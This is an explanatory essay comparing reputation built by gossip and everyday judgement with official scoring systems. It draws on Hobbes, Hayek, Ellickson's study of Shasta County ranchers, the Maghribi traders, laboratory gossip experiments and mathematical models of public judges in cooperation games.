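# Reputation by everyday judgement and reputation by official score: how they differ and what each costs

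## What is being compared

Reputation is the opinion that people hold of a person, a firm or anyone else whose conduct matters to them. They form it from past behaviour and use it to decide whom to lend to, hire, buy from or avoid. It also gives people a reason to behave well now if they expect to need a loan or a job later. The security writer Bruce Schneier emphasises this second effect in his 2015 essay *Reputation in the Information Age*, published on his site Schneier on Security. He describes reputation as a security mechanism, in which the promise of a better reputation and the threat of a worse one keep people trustworthy.

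The older form of reputation is interpersonal. It is what people come to think of someone through dealings, observation and talk, with no one in charge of the result. Much of this talk is gossip, meaning any talk that judges an absent person, favourably or not. The newer form is institutional scoring, in which a state body or firm (the scorer) records conduct, turns the record into a score, rating or list, and attaches consequences to it. Both forms lead to sanctions, meaning any penalty that others impose for conduct, from a snub to a travel ban.

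Chrysanthos Dellarocas, who studies online markets, defines reputation as a summary of someone's past actions within a particular community, in a form that helps other members decide whether and how to deal with that person (quoted on the P2P Foundation's *Reputation* page). The limit to one community is useful, because a lender learns nothing about a surgeon's debts from her good name in the operating theatre. The word "summary" fits a credit score, but it fits village opinion less well, because nobody in a village draws up a summary and everyone who has bought the miller's flour has their own opinion of him. In a paper on online feedback, Dellarocas nonetheless stresses continuity, describing such feedback as ancient word of mouth to which the internet has given a new significance.

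### The four jobs of a reputation system

In *Taxonomy of trust*, Marti and Garcia-Molina (2006) divided reputation systems into three components in order to design better ones for peer-to-peer networks, where computers exchange files or services directly. The components are gathering information about each member's conduct, scoring and ranking the members, and responding by choosing reliable partners, rewarding contributors and punishing cheats.

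The same division works for people, but spreading the judgement has to be added as a separate step, because a person can see bad conduct, form a judgement and then say nothing. A buyer on an auction site may keep quiet about a bad deal for fear that the seller will post a bad rating in return, and businesses often collect complaints from customers without publishing them. The four steps are therefore observing conduct, combining the observations into a judgement, spreading the judgement, and acting on it.

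Interpersonal reputation and institutional scoring differ in who does each of these jobs and who can change the rules, such as what counts as bad conduct, how much it counts and what consequences it has. Five cases show the range.

| Case | Observes | Combines | Spreads | Acts | Can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village gossip | Neighbours | Each neighbour separately | Neighbours, by talk | Each neighbour | No one, by decision |
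| Trade association's word of mouth | Members, in their deals | Each member separately | Members, at meetings and by private enquiry | Members; the association, by expulsion | Members jointly, for admission and expulsion |
| Online marketplace rating | Buyers and sellers | The firm's formula | The firm, on its site | Buyers; the firm, by closing accounts | The firm |
| Credit bureau | Lenders | The bureau | The bureau, to its customers | Lenders | The bureau, within the law |
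| Government blacklist | Officials and courts | Officials | The agency | Whoever the law obliges to act | The government |

In village gossip, the same people observe conduct, judge it and set the standards for judging it. A woman who lends out her ladder and never gets it back sees what the borrower did and judges it herself, and the people she tells weigh her word by what they think of her. The standards change only as many people separately change their opinions.

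A trade association leaves the judging to its members but gives them more chances to share their opinions of one another. It can also add a formal sanction, expulsion. Its committee can change the conditions of membership but not what one dealer thinks of another.

A marketplace rating mixes everyday judgement with official scoring, because users supply the observations and the firm combines them. In eBay's early system, buyer and seller could each give the other a plus one, a zero or a minus one, and the site showed the running total beside the user's name. Amazon let its users import their eBay ratings for a time, but stopped after eBay protested that it owned them.

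A credit bureau reports a borrower's conduct to people who have never met him. Schneier contrasts this with lending in small towns, where lenders relied on personal knowledge, favoured their own circle and discriminated against outsiders. He argues that this kind of lending could not grow, and that credit reports and scores let people borrow from strangers halfway across the country.

With a government blacklist, the people who carry out the penalty have no say in who deserves it. If officials put a man on a no-fly list, an airline clerk must refuse to let him board, even if the clerk thinks well of him.

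The power to set a score's rules is easy to overlook because a formula looks like simple arithmetic. Suppose one seller has 950 positive and 50 negative ratings, and another has 100 positive ratings and no negative ones. If each positive rating counts as +1 and each negative as −1, the first seller leads on a running total, by 900 to 100, but the second leads on an average, by 1.0 to 0.9. A firm that switches from totals to averages reverses their order, though neither seller has done anything.

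The weights given to ratings matter as much. *A Reputation System for Artificial Societies* (Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues, 2018) proposed a formula for online communities in which a rating counts for more when the rater has a high reputation and when the deal is large. If a member with a reputation of 0.9 gives a plus one and a member with 0.1 gives a minus one, for deals of equal value, the formula yields 0.8, while a plain average yields zero. In trials, a simple version left a very few members with very high values and everyone else at zero, so the designers added a logarithm to spread the values out. The change was reasonable, but it also meant that a handful of people decided how much standing everybody else should have, which no one in a village is in a position to do.

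### Personal and global reputation

Another difference is between personal and global reputation, which De Filippi, Shimony and Tenorio-Fornés distinguish in *Reputation*, an entry on systems built on blockchains (shared ledgers that need no central operator). In a personal system, each observer holds their own value for each other member. In a global system, every member has one value, which the whole community treats as the legitimate one.

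Replacing everyday judgement with an official score loses a lot of detail. In a village of 200 people, each can hold an opinion of the 199 others, which makes 39,800 opinions, while a global register holds only 200 numbers. The lost detail is mostly disagreement, which can be informative. Balázs Bodó of the University of Amsterdam made this objection in a comment on the entry, using the example of Donald Trump, whom one group of voters rates very high and another very low, even though they are neighbours. An average of the two describes neither group. Bodó added that people trust someone to do a particular thing, so a score can mislead if it doesn't specify what that thing is, and that mixing measurable facts with opinions makes matters worse.

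Personal reputation is also limited, because nobody can evaluate everybody. De Filippi and colleagues describe the usual remedy, a "web of trust", in which a person judges a stranger by relying on reports from people she already trusts, roughly as someone might ask a friend about a plumber. A central platform can easily produce global reputation values, but they are much harder to protect without one, since one person can open many accounts and use them to vouch for himself.

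A reputation system can give each member a single value that applies for everyone without having a single authority. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed a method that gives every computer in a file-sharing network "a unique global trust value" based on its history of uploads, and the computers work the values out together. Conversely, Kolonin and colleagues list arrangements in which several agencies each keep their own independent reputations for the same people. Whether opinions can differ is therefore a separate question from whether someone controls the formula. Village gossip allows differing opinions and has no controller, a government blacklist is the opposite on both counts, and systems between them can combine these features either way.

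### The problem of order

The comparison reflects an old dispute in political theory about how people manage to live together. The classic argument for a central power comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who lived through the Civil War of the 1640s. In *The Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with allies. They therefore have similar hopes of getting what they want, and they become enemies when two want what only one can have, so each has a reason to strike first. Others fight over slights to their reputation, for "a word, a smile, a different opinion". Without a common power that they all fear, they live in a state of war, by which Hobbes means a constant readiness to fight rather than continual battle. Promises do not help, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Hobbes's solution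 is for everyone to give their power to one man or one assembly and submit their judgements to that ruler's.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* describes the condition Hobbes feared as one of "perfectly private judgment", with no recognized authority to settle disputes and enforce the outcome. Interpersonal reputation consists of private judgement, so Hobbes's argument applies to it directly. Hobbes gives two more reasons for distrust. He says bees and ants can live together without a ruler partly because they lack the art of words, which some people use to "represent to others that which is good in the likeness of evil". He also writes that where people lived in small families, robbing other families was a trade and greater spoils brought greater honour, so reputation rewarded plunder.

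The best-known modern reply is that much order arises without a designer. In *Kinds of Order in Society*, an essay first published in the 1960s, the Austrian-born economist Hayek (1981) distinguishes an organization, which someone arranges according to a plan, from a spontaneous order, which forms when many people follow common rules while each responds to his own circumstances. Language, morals, law and money formed in this second way. Hayek compares a spontaneous order to a crystal, which nobody can build by placing the molecules. A chemist can create the conditions in which a crystal forms, but cannot choose where each molecule goes.

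In his reply, Hayek still sees a need for the state, because some rules hold only if people are made to obey them, and enforcement takes an organization. He says every complex society uses both spontaneous order and organization, for different tasks. He rejects a central authority that issues commands to the members of a spontaneous order, and he wants general rules that let people find their own positions instead of assigning a status to particular individuals. A court that enforces the same contract law for everyone easily meets that last condition, but a public register that ranks named citizens seems hard to reconcile with it.

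Reputation is the test case between the two positions because both sides need it. Hayek relied on it in a 1946 lecture, which the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) republished online as *The Meaning of Competition* (2016). He argued that buyers know little about most goods and make up for it through their experience with the people who supply them, so competition is largely "competition for reputation or good will". The Libertarianism.org entry *Hobbes, Thomas (1588-1676)* lists reputation and peer pressure among the means of security that Hobbes overlooked.

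In *Leviathan*, Hobbes imagines a "fool" who says that breaking a promise is reasonable whenever it pays. Hobbes answers that people unite for defence and will not knowingly accept a promise-breaker, so he can survive among them only through their error, which no sensible person would count on. This is an argument from reputation, and it requires only that others refuse the man's company. *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes’s Claim* (2015) notes that the reply has left many commentators unconvinced. Its summary of the argument includes the condition that causes the trouble, which is that the fool loses the cooperation of others "if caught".

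Suppose a trader can gain *g* by cheating today. With probability *p*, the people he deals with hear about it and he loses future business worth *L*. Cheating loses him money on average if *p* × *L* is greater than *g*. If he stands to gain 100 and his future business is worth 400, the probability that they hear must be above one in four to make cheating unprofitable. *p* depends on whether people observe the cheating and spread the news. *L* depends on whether those who hear are willing to act on it, and on how easily he can find new customers who haven't heard. Hobbes believed that without a sovereign these quantities are too small to deter cheating, while his critics believe they are often large enough. Their disagreement is therefore partly factual, and the answer can vary from one setting to the next.

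Part of the disagreement is about what people are like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out rival readings of why Hobbes thought private judgement leads to war. On one reading, rational people may be caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither cheated. Reputation can help in that case, since it adds a later penalty for cheating. If the trouble is instead that people are short-sighted, or that a proud and spiteful few set off the rest, a later penalty will restrain them less. The encyclopedia also records the objection that people have always been bound by family, friendship and clan, and answers that small groups may fight for the same reasons as individuals. Reputation may well keep the peace within a clan without preventing fights between clans.

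Someone judging a particular system can first ask whether the people concerned can do all four jobs themselves, as the Californian cattle ranchers whom Robert Ellickson studied largely did in their disputes over stray animals. If they cannot, the next question is what a shared record adds. Hayek's argument that useful knowledge is scattered among many people, and China's experience with scoring conduct, are both reasons to ask what the resulting score measures and what it leaves out. The next questions are how wrong judgements arise, how people can clear an undeserved bad name, and who answers for a judgement, since opinion can press on people as hard as law, as Locke and Mill both saw. Then comes the question of who can exploit the system for their own advantage and who can use it to harm others. Only after that does it make sense to ask which of the four jobs should stay with the people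 concerned, which should go to an institution, and who should be able to change the rules.

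## When everyday judgement is enough

Cattle ranchers in Shasta County, northern California, did all four jobs of a reputation system themselves. They saw what a neighbour did, judged it, talked about it and acted on it, and they hardly ever went to court. Ellickson (1986) describes this in *Of Coase and Cattle*, although he had gone there to test something else.

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, a law making ranchers pay for the damage their stray cattle did would not change how many cattle they kept or what fences they built. The rancher and the farmer would make whatever deal suited them both, and the law would only determine who paid whom. Shasta County was a good place to test this because its law varied from place to place. On "open range", which covered most of the county, a rancher generally owed nothing if his cattle strayed by accident onto unfenced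 land. Where the county's elected board had "closed" the range, he had to pay. Ellickson interviewed 28 landowners and a larger number of officials, lawyers, insurance adjusters and others who dealt with strays, and he searched the court records. He found that the law made no difference to the fences, as Coase would have predicted, but this was because the neighbours ignored the law, not because they bargained around it.

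### What the ranchers did about stray cattle

Nearly all the ranchers believed that an owner should answer for his animals, whatever the local law was. When a cow turned up in the wrong field, the landowner telephoned its owner. The call counted as a favour, since a cow is valuable. The owner came promptly, apologised and thanked the caller, and nobody mentioned money. If fetching the cow was inconvenient, it stayed with the neighbour's herd until the next round-up, perhaps months later, and ate feed worth $10 to $100. The largest ranchers told Ellickson that they had never charged anyone for this or been charged themselves.

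People put up with small losses from their neighbours' animals partly because deer caused losses anyway. Thousands of deer crossed the area every year, and one rancher expected to find 30 or 40 in his hayfield each night. Most people also expected their own animals to stray sooner or later, so the losses would roughly even out.

When losses between two neighbours did not even out, the one who was losing kept a tally in his head. The tally covered everything the two did for each other, including water, fence repairs and turns in the volunteer fire department, so a rancher whose cattle had eaten some of a farmer's crop could make up for it in another way. Some people liked to be owed. Larry Brennan lost six or seven tons of hay, worth $300 to $500, to the cattle of Frank Ellis, who ran a large ranch. Ellis told him to take some hay from his barn, but Brennan declined, partly because he thought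 he should not have stacked his hay in the open and partly because he preferred to have Ellis in his debt. Cash seemed cold, so if your goat ate your neighbour's tomatoes, the neighbourly thing was to help replant them.

An owner who let his debts mount up met stronger measures, the mildest of which was gossip. It carried weight because some families had ranched there for generations and meant to stay. One resident said that he had deliberately spread the word about a rancher who was rude when collecting his strays, and that the rancher had then apologised. If gossip failed, a neighbour might drive the stray cattle somewhere that made them very hard for the owner to fetch. After that came threats to the animals. Six landowners told Ellickson, unprompted, that they had threatened to kill a trespassing animal, and he learned of two people who had shot cattle. When one rancher told a law enforcement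 official that he wanted to castrate a bull that kept getting in, the official promised "deaf ears".

Ellickson thought that fear of having one's cattle killed was one of the main reasons for good order in Shasta County, California, even though killing a neighbour's cattle is a crime there. Order therefore depended on more than gossip. Anyone who wants to leave a job to everyday judgement should ask what people will do to someone who ignores the gossip, and whether that is acceptable.

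Residents of Ellickson's study area would probably not sue each other over stray livestock. In most years nobody filed a suit in the county's courts for damage by stray animals or the cost of feeding them. An adjuster for the company that insured most of the ranchers could not recall any rancher making a claim for such damage in twenty years. Ellickson found only two disputes in the area that had reached lawyers, and other residents tended to describe the four people involved as "bad apples" or "odd ducks".

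### Ellickson's hypothesis

In his 1991 book *Order Without Law*, Ellickson generalised these findings into the hypothesis that members of a close-knit group develop norms that maximise their total welfare in everyday dealings with one another. A group is close-knit if power is spread widely among its members, which makes cheating less worthwhile, and news about them travels easily, which makes cheating harder to hide.

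The hypothesis has narrow limits, as an anonymous reviewer on the blog Astral Codex Ten explains. It covers only "workaday" affairs, which presuppose rules against murder and theft, and it excludes charity. "Welfare" means what things are worth to an ordinary member of the group, because neighbours cannot know how much each person values them. Someone who finds stray cattle unbearable gets no extra protection, though someone with an unusually valuable crop might.

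Ellickson's best evidence outside Shasta County comes from whaling, where crews often disputed who owned a whale that one ship had harpooned and another had caught. Right whales swim weakly and seldom broke free, and the whalers who hunted them gave a whale to whoever had a line attached to it. Sperm whales often broke free, and the crew that harpooned one first could claim it as long as they kept up the chase and the finder had not started cutting it up. This rule led to more arguments, but it let whalers use better methods for catching an animal that was harder to hold. The whalers seem to have fitted their norms to the conditions of each hunt, as the hypothesis predicts.

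The hypothesis is hard to test strictly, however, because, as the reviewer notes, a supporter can easily infer what people value from the norms they follow, and the norms will then always appear to give people what they value. A proper test would measure the values some other way. Ellickson mostly compares the norms he found with plausible alternatives and argues that the alternatives would have cost more, so his cases make the hypothesis credible but don't prove it.

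Whaling also shows that a group whose norms settle its members' quarrels well can still fail at a task that needs everyone to take part. In "The Irrelevance of Law", his review of the book in *Reason*, David Friedman pointed out that two captains gain by agreeing who owns a harpooned whale even if no other captain joins them, but gain nothing by agreeing to spare some whales, because other ships will catch them. So whalers developed norms of ownership but none of conservation, and hunted one species after another almost to extinction.

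### Who counted as a neighbour

In *Beastly Neighbors*, her 1993 review of the book, the anthropologist Barbara Yngvesson asked who belonged to the close-knit group. Besides the ranchers, the county had many owners of "ranchettes", small plots bought mostly by retired people and others from the cities. The ranchers had known one another and the county's officials for years, and the officials depended on their support. The ranchette owners had few allies, and even ranchers who fenced in their own cattle tended to side with other ranchers. Yngvesson doubted that power in such a divided group was spread as evenly as the hypothesis requires.

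Frank Ellis is her best example. By 1981 he was running two or three thousand cattle loose, and at least eight ranchette owners had built fences at their own expense to keep them out. He did not care what these people said about him. They guessed that he might care what other large ranchers thought and complained to the directors of the Cattlemen's Association, but he did not care about that either. One ranchette owner, Doug Heinz, seized three of the cattle and later sued for his costs. Ellis's insurer paid him $300, plus $100 towards his lawyer. Heinz also organised a petition to close the range, which drew 42 signatures, while a rival petition to keep it open drew 146.

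Ellickson treated Ellis and Heinz as exceptions who had never learned the local norms. Yngvesson thought fights like theirs helped decide what the norms were and whom they favoured. She also found the evidence on gossip thin, since it consisted of general remarks that people gossiped all the time and a few people's reports of their own gossiping. Lawsuits might have been scarce only because suing cost more than the damage was worth, or because courts had little patience with quarrels between neighbours.

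Cost does not explain the ranchers' restraint very well. A claim on a neighbour's insurance is much cheaper than a lawsuit, yet the ranchers almost never made one. Half of the landowners Ellickson quoted on the virtue of putting up with losses owned land in closed range, where the law favoured them. Yngvesson's explanation fits the ranchette owners better. They did telephone officials, and each year they or other homeowners brought two or three insurance claims against ranchers. Ellickson's sample cannot show how many of them put up with damage out of neighbourliness and how many out of resignation, because he sought out people who had been active in the disputes and thought they were probably older, wealthier and longer settled than average.

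Even if Ellickson was right about total welfare, some people may still have done badly. *Among the Tribes of Shasta County* (1993), another review essay on the book, notes his assumption that concerns about distribution play no part in shaping these norms. Suppose a norm saves the ranchers $30,000 a year and costs the ranchette owners $10,000. It passes Ellickson's test because it raises the total by $20,000, even though the ranchette owners lose. A newcomer deciding whether to rely on local opinion would want to know which group he would be in.

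### Trade at a distance

Unlike ranchers, who could see their neighbours' fields, merchants who send goods overseas cannot watch the agents who sell them. An agent can always claim that prices were low or that some of the cargo was spoiled.

The best-known case is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa who worked around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Many of their letters survived in a Cairo synagogue's store of discarded papers. In articles published from 1989 onwards, the economic historian Avner Greif used these letters to argue that the traders formed a coalition. They hired one another as agents, reported on one another's conduct in their business letters, and all refused to employ any agent who had cheated one of them. When a trader accused an agent in Jerusalem of embezzling his money, Greif reported, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped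 dealing with the man.

Collective refusal matters because it multiplies the loss. Suppose an agent works for ten merchants, each worth 40 to him in future business, and he can steal 100 from one of them. The theft is profitable if only the victim drops him, since he loses 40, but not if all ten do, since he then loses 400.

Such a scheme is vulnerable because the nine merchants who have lost nothing may be tempted to keep a capable agent who cheated someone else. Greif argued that an agent with a bad name is more expensive to employ, even for them. Since few others will ever hire him, he has little future income to protect and more reason to steal, so an employer would have to pay him extra to keep him honest. Each merchant therefore has a selfish reason to avoid him, and nobody needs to organise the boycott.

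In 2012 Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie, also economic historians, went back to the letters and argued that none of Greif's examples showed a coalition at work. In their reading, the traders used courts when they needed to, did business with people outside the group, and relied on reputation in much the same way as other medieval merchants. Greif replied that many of the lawsuits they cited had nothing to do with long-distance trade, and that courts played only a small part in keeping agents honest.

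Much of this dispute concerns how to read a few incomplete letters. A merchant in Sicily who breaks with an accused agent may be taking part in a collective punishment or just protecting his own money, and the letter can look the same either way. Neither side denies that merchants cared about their reputations, but they disagree about whether shunning by the group could sustain distant trade with hardly any help from the law. It would be unwise to do without courts based on the Maghribi case.

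### Experiments with gossip

Field studies cannot easily separate gossip from everything else that neighbours share, so researchers often use a public goods game in the laboratory. In a typical version, four people each receive 10 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. If all four give everything, each ends up with 20. If three give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the fourth ends up with 25 and the others with 15. When players have no way to hold one another to account, they usually give less and less over repeated rounds.

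In a 2014 study by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Michael Schultz, 216 people played such a game in changing groups. In some versions, players could send information about a former partner to that person's next group, and in one the new group could also exclude someone. Players readily shared this information, and those who received it used it to avoid selfish players. People who were excluded gave as much afterwards as those who had never been excluded. Cooperation could grow because generous players were less likely to end up in a group with people who would exploit them.

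In 2016, Junhui Wu, Daniel Balliet and Paul Van Lange used a public goods game to compare gossip with costly punishment, in which a player pays to reduce another's earnings. They found that the option to gossip promoted cooperation more and left players with more money.

Other people's disapproval seems to influence behaviour even when it can't follow anyone outside the group. Simpson, Willer and Harrell (2017), in *The Enforcement of Moral Boundaries Promotes Cooperation and Prosocial Behavior in Groups*, had anonymous strangers play nine rounds in groups of four. In some groups, members could rate each other's behaviour after every round, from "very immoral" to "very moral". Unlike gossip, these ratings went directly to the person being judged. In other groups, members could pay to reward or fine one another, and in a control group they could do neither. Members who expected to be rated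 gave 49 percent more than the control group in the first round, before anyone had been rated. By the last round, the groups with ratings and the groups with rewards and fines were both giving more than twice as much as the control group.

The two methods differed more in their side effects. People who were fined often fined the same people back in the next round, but people who received bad ratings did not tend to retaliate. Rewards and fines also used up money. Groups with ratings earned 28 percent more than the control group, while groups with rewards and fines did not earn significantly more than it. In a pilot study by the same researchers, ratings raised contributions only when they concerned morality, not competence. This fits Shasta County, where a rancher risked being known as a bad neighbour rather than a bad judge of cattle.

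Other results are less encouraging. Samu, Számadó and Takács (2020), in *Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation*, put 160 people in Budapest into groups of 20 to play a prisoner's dilemma with partners the computer picked at random. Two cooperating players earned 1,500 forints each and two cheats 500 each, but a cheat who met a cooperator earned 2,500 while the cooperator earned nothing. After five rounds, players could gossip by sending a happy, neutral or sad face about other players, whom they knew by number, and each player kept private scores of the rest. The researchers varied whether players had a limited supply of points to give out and whether a high score earned money.

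Cooperation rose significantly in only one of the four versions, from 21.1 to 32.9 percent, where points were scarce and worth money. In every version it later fell back to its starting level or below, although most of the gossip matched what people had done. One reason may be that players took little notice of whom somebody had cheated. A player who refused to cooperate with a known cheat lost standing much as if he had cheated an honest person, which discourages people from punishing cheats. It may also have mattered that players could not choose their partners. Samu and colleagues also suggest that the temptation to cheat may have been too strong for any reputation system to overcome.

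A computer simulation suggests the same difference between assigned and chosen partners. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* (Testori, Hemelrijk and Beersma, 2022) modelled agents that met in pairs, cooperated or cheated, and told their next partner about the last one. Some agents always told the truth, some always claimed that their last partner had cheated, and some reported only bad conduct. The study compared them with agents that relied on their own experience, which is a stricter test than comparing gossip with no reputation at all.

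When the simulated agents met partners at random, lies and one-sided reports lowered cooperation. Truthful gossip made little difference if agents started out as likely to cheat as to cooperate, and helped only if most of them were already inclined to cooperate or if they overlooked a partner's first few offences. Where cheating is common, truthful gossip is mostly bad news, and the agents responded to it by cheating more. Once agents could choose their partners, cooperation rose from 15–25 percent to 85–90 percent, whatever kind of gossip they heard. The agents never checked whether a gossip was reliable, as people often do, so the simulation probably overstates the harm that lies cause. But its results fit the human experiments, where gossip worked best when people could use it to decide whom to deal with.

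Motives also matter outside the simulation. Wittek and Giardini (2023) argue in *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation* that people gossip mostly because they enjoy it, and that such gossip has little effect on reputations. On their account, gossip affects a person's reputation only when the people talking have the group's norms in mind, so frequent gossip does not necessarily keep people honest.

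In 2026 researchers extended these experiments to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose their actions. The agents sustained cooperation by judging one another. Language models are trained on human writing, in which people often warn each other about cheats, so the agents may have been following a human habit more than working out its advantages. A bad reputation also deters an agent only if the agent cannot easily return under a new name.

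### Signs that it will fail

Everyday judgement becomes less reliable as a group grows, because fewer members see any one person's conduct and more have to rely on gossip. There is no known size at which it breaks down. Ellickson thought size mattered only through its effects on gossip and on people's power over one another. The reviewer on Astral Codex Ten guessed that Ellickson's study area had between 300 and 1,000 people, but Ellickson did not know the figure.

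In theory, reputation can support cooperation in much larger groups through indirect reciprocity, in which people help those known to have helped others. But Giardini, Balliet and colleagues (2021), in *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation*, point out that the standard models assume everyone shares an accurate record of everyone's past actions. Gossip does not provide such a record. If most of the people deciding whether to trust a man have never met him or anyone who knows him, they will need another source of information.

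Everyday judgement is also less likely to be enough in one-off dealings, which the ranchers themselves treated differently. Bob Moquet and his brother, who let their cattle roam in the traditional way, filed many small claims against motorists who had killed their animals. Yngvesson reports that Ellickson thought these suits less out of place than suits between neighbours, because truck drivers were strangers. A driver passing through owes no one a favour, will not hear the gossip and has no reason to care about it. The same holds for a tourist's taxi ride or a single purchase from an unknown seller.

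Power is lopsided when the injured people have nothing the offender wants. Ellis grazed thousands of cattle and kept a lawyer on retainer, while his neighbours had a few animals each and no way to make him need their help. Some of them reportedly stole and ate his cattle. In the end John Caton, the district's elected supervisor, told Ellis he would support closing the range unless Ellis fenced three miles of road. Ellis built the fence, which may have cost him $10,000. It protected motorists but did nothing for Heinz and others whose land lay between the fence and Ellis's ranch.

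People who can easily leave have less to fear from a bad reputation. The president of the Cattlemen's Association told the county board that informal pressure would not work on Ellis because he had not been in the county long enough, though Ellis had lived there for about a decade. Heinz was already planning a house in the city of Redding while he fought his case, and he moved there days after the board rejected his petition. Ellis, whose banks had begun to seize his cattle, left for another county three months later.

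## What a shared record adds

Strangers can learn something about each other from a shared record, which they often cannot do through gossip. A record can also help people who see plenty of each other's conduct, because they may still disagree about who behaved well. In some mathematical models of indirect reciprocity, such disagreement alone is enough to end cooperation.

### The donation game

The models use a simple exchange called the donation game. One person, the donor, can pay a cost *c* to give another person a larger benefit *b*. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 5, two people who help each other each gain 4, and two who refuse each other gain nothing. Someone who accepts help and gives none gains 5, so refusing leaves him better off unless other people later refuse to help him because of it.

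*Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (Kessinger and Plotkin, 2024) models a large population in which everyone repeatedly plays this game with everyone else. Conditional helpers help anyone in good standing and refuse anyone in bad standing, while defectors help nobody. People tend to copy those who earn more, so cooperation is stable if a few defectors among conditional helpers earn less than the helpers.

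Standing depends on a norm called Stern Judging. An observer approves of a donor who helps someone good or refuses someone bad, and disapproves of one who helps someone bad or refuses someone good. If Shasta County had followed this norm, a neighbour who drove Frank Ellis's stray cattle home would have damaged his own reputation. Though harsh, the norm gives people a reason to withhold help from cheats. When everyone agrees about who is good, it also supports more cooperation than other norms of similar simplicity.

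### Why private judgement collapses

Under private assessment, each person judges others from their own observations. In the model, each observer watches one randomly chosen act by each person and occasionally misjudges it. Suppose Ann helps Carl because she thinks well of him. Ben once saw Carl refuse to help somebody and thinks badly of him, so he thinks badly of Ann too. When Ben then refuses to help Ann, her friends think badly of him.

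Disagreement of this kind grows quickly. A conditional helper is in good standing with an observer when they agree about the person he helped or refused. If everyone starts out in good standing with 99 percent of the others, two people will agree about a third person roughly 98 percent of the time. After one round of judging, everyone is therefore in good standing with only 98 percent of the others. Over the next six rounds the share falls to 96, 93, 86, 76, 64 and 54 percent, and it settles at half, even if nobody makes another mistake.

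At that point conduct no longer affects standing. Two observers whose opinions are effectively random agree half the time, so half the population approves of any conditional helper. Half also approves of any defector, because refusing to help someone looks right to observers who think badly of that person, and half of observers do. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, both receive 2.5 on average from each of the others, but only the conditional helper loses 0.5 by helping. The defector is therefore better off whatever *b* and *c* are, and people copy defectors until nobody helps anyone.

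### One public judge

Public assessment replaces these separate opinions with those of a single judge, who watches everyone, applies the same norm and broadcasts a verdict on each person. The judge errs with probability *u*, approving of a bad act or disapproving of a good one.

Conditional helpers and the judge now always agree about the recipient because they all go by the broadcast. Every act of a conditional helper therefore deserves approval, and he gets it with probability 1 − *u*. A defector gets approval if he refuses someone in good standing and the judge makes a mistake, which has probability (1 − *u*)*u*. He also gets it if he refuses someone the judge has wrongly marked as bad and the judge makes no mistake this time, which has probability *u*(1 − *u*). He is therefore in good standing with probability 2*u*(1 − *u*).

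Conditional helpers earn (1 − *u*)(*b* − *c*) on average, and a rare defector among them earns 2*u*(1 − *u*)*b*. Dividing both by 1 − *u* shows that the defector earns less when *b* − *c* is greater than 2*ub*, which rearranges to Kessinger and Plotkin's condition:

*b*/*c* > 1 + 2*u*/(1 − 2*u*)

If the judge errs 5 percent of the time, cooperation is stable as long as the recipient gains more than about 1.11 times what the helper gives up. If the recipient gains five times what the helper gives up, cooperation is stable even when the judge errs almost 40 percent of the time.

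An error rate of 39 percent is remarkably high, and it means that 39 percent of conditional helpers are in bad standing at any moment, though none of them has broken the norm. Conditional helpers are in good standing 61 percent of the time and defectors 48 percent. That gap is just enough to make defecting unprofitable, since defectors earn 2.38 per dealing and conditional helpers earn 2.44. The condition depends only on which of the two earns more, so it leaves out the harm a mistake does to the person misjudged. The model also spreads mistakes evenly because everyone gets a new verdict each round, whereas a real person wrongly marked as untrustworthy may keep the mark for years.

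In the model, cooperation depends more on agreement than on accuracy. It disappears when people judge privately, even if each errs only 1 percent of the time, but survives when they rely on a public judge who errs 39 percent of the time. This is a strong argument for a common source of judgement, but not evidence that a particular scorer judges well.

Kessinger and Plotkin also calculate what a judge would be worth to the population. Without one everybody ends up with nothing, so people should be willing to pay up to what they gain, (*b* − *c*)(1 − *u*), which is 3.8 out of a possible 4 per dealing if the judge errs 5 percent of the time. They treat the payment as a tax, which creates temptations to evade it and to bribe the judge. The figure is an upper limit, because they assume people have no other way to agree.

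### More than one judge

*Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2021) simulates populations of 50 people with a panel in place of the single judge. Each member judges people separately, and the panel broadcasts that a person is good only if enough members approve. A strict panel requires approval from every member, while a tolerant panel requires it from only one. The panel that produced the most cooperation always had more than one member, and two were usually enough.

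A strict pair is better than a single judge at catching defectors because a defector has to be lucky twice. The price is that an honest person needs two correct verdicts. Applying Kessinger and Plotkin's formulas to judges who each err 5 percent of the time gives these results:

| Judges | Conditional helpers in bad standing | Defectors in good standing | *b*/*c* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 9.5% | 1.11 |
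| Two, both must approve | 9.75% | 1.9% | 1.02 |
| Two, either may approve | 0.25% | 10.2% | 1.11 |

A tolerant pair almost eliminates false positives and deters defectors about as well as one judge does, but in the simulations strict panels produced the most cooperation under Stern Judging. This is probably because the simulations included a third kind of person, who helps everyone. Under a tolerant pair hardly anyone is in bad standing, so these people almost never lose their good standing for helping a defector. They can therefore multiply, and defectors can survive on their help.

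Tolerant panels did best under two other norms, Scoring and Shunning. Under Scoring, people approve of all help and disapprove of every refusal. Under Shunning, they disapprove of anyone who deals with a bad person, even by refusing to help. Under either norm, one meeting with a bad person can start a cascade of refusals, which a tolerant panel tends to stop. How strict a judge should be therefore depends on what people already think of someone who refuses to help a bad person.

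People must also be willing to follow the broadcast instead of their own opinions. Radzvilavicius and colleagues found that this habit often spreads by imitation, and that once nearly everyone has it, people who rely on their own judgement do worse, because they sometimes refuse to help someone the panel calls good and then lose their own good standing. The same pressure would keep an inaccurate record in use, since even someone who knows that the official verdict on a neighbour is wrong would do worse by acting on that knowledge.

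### Agreement without a judge

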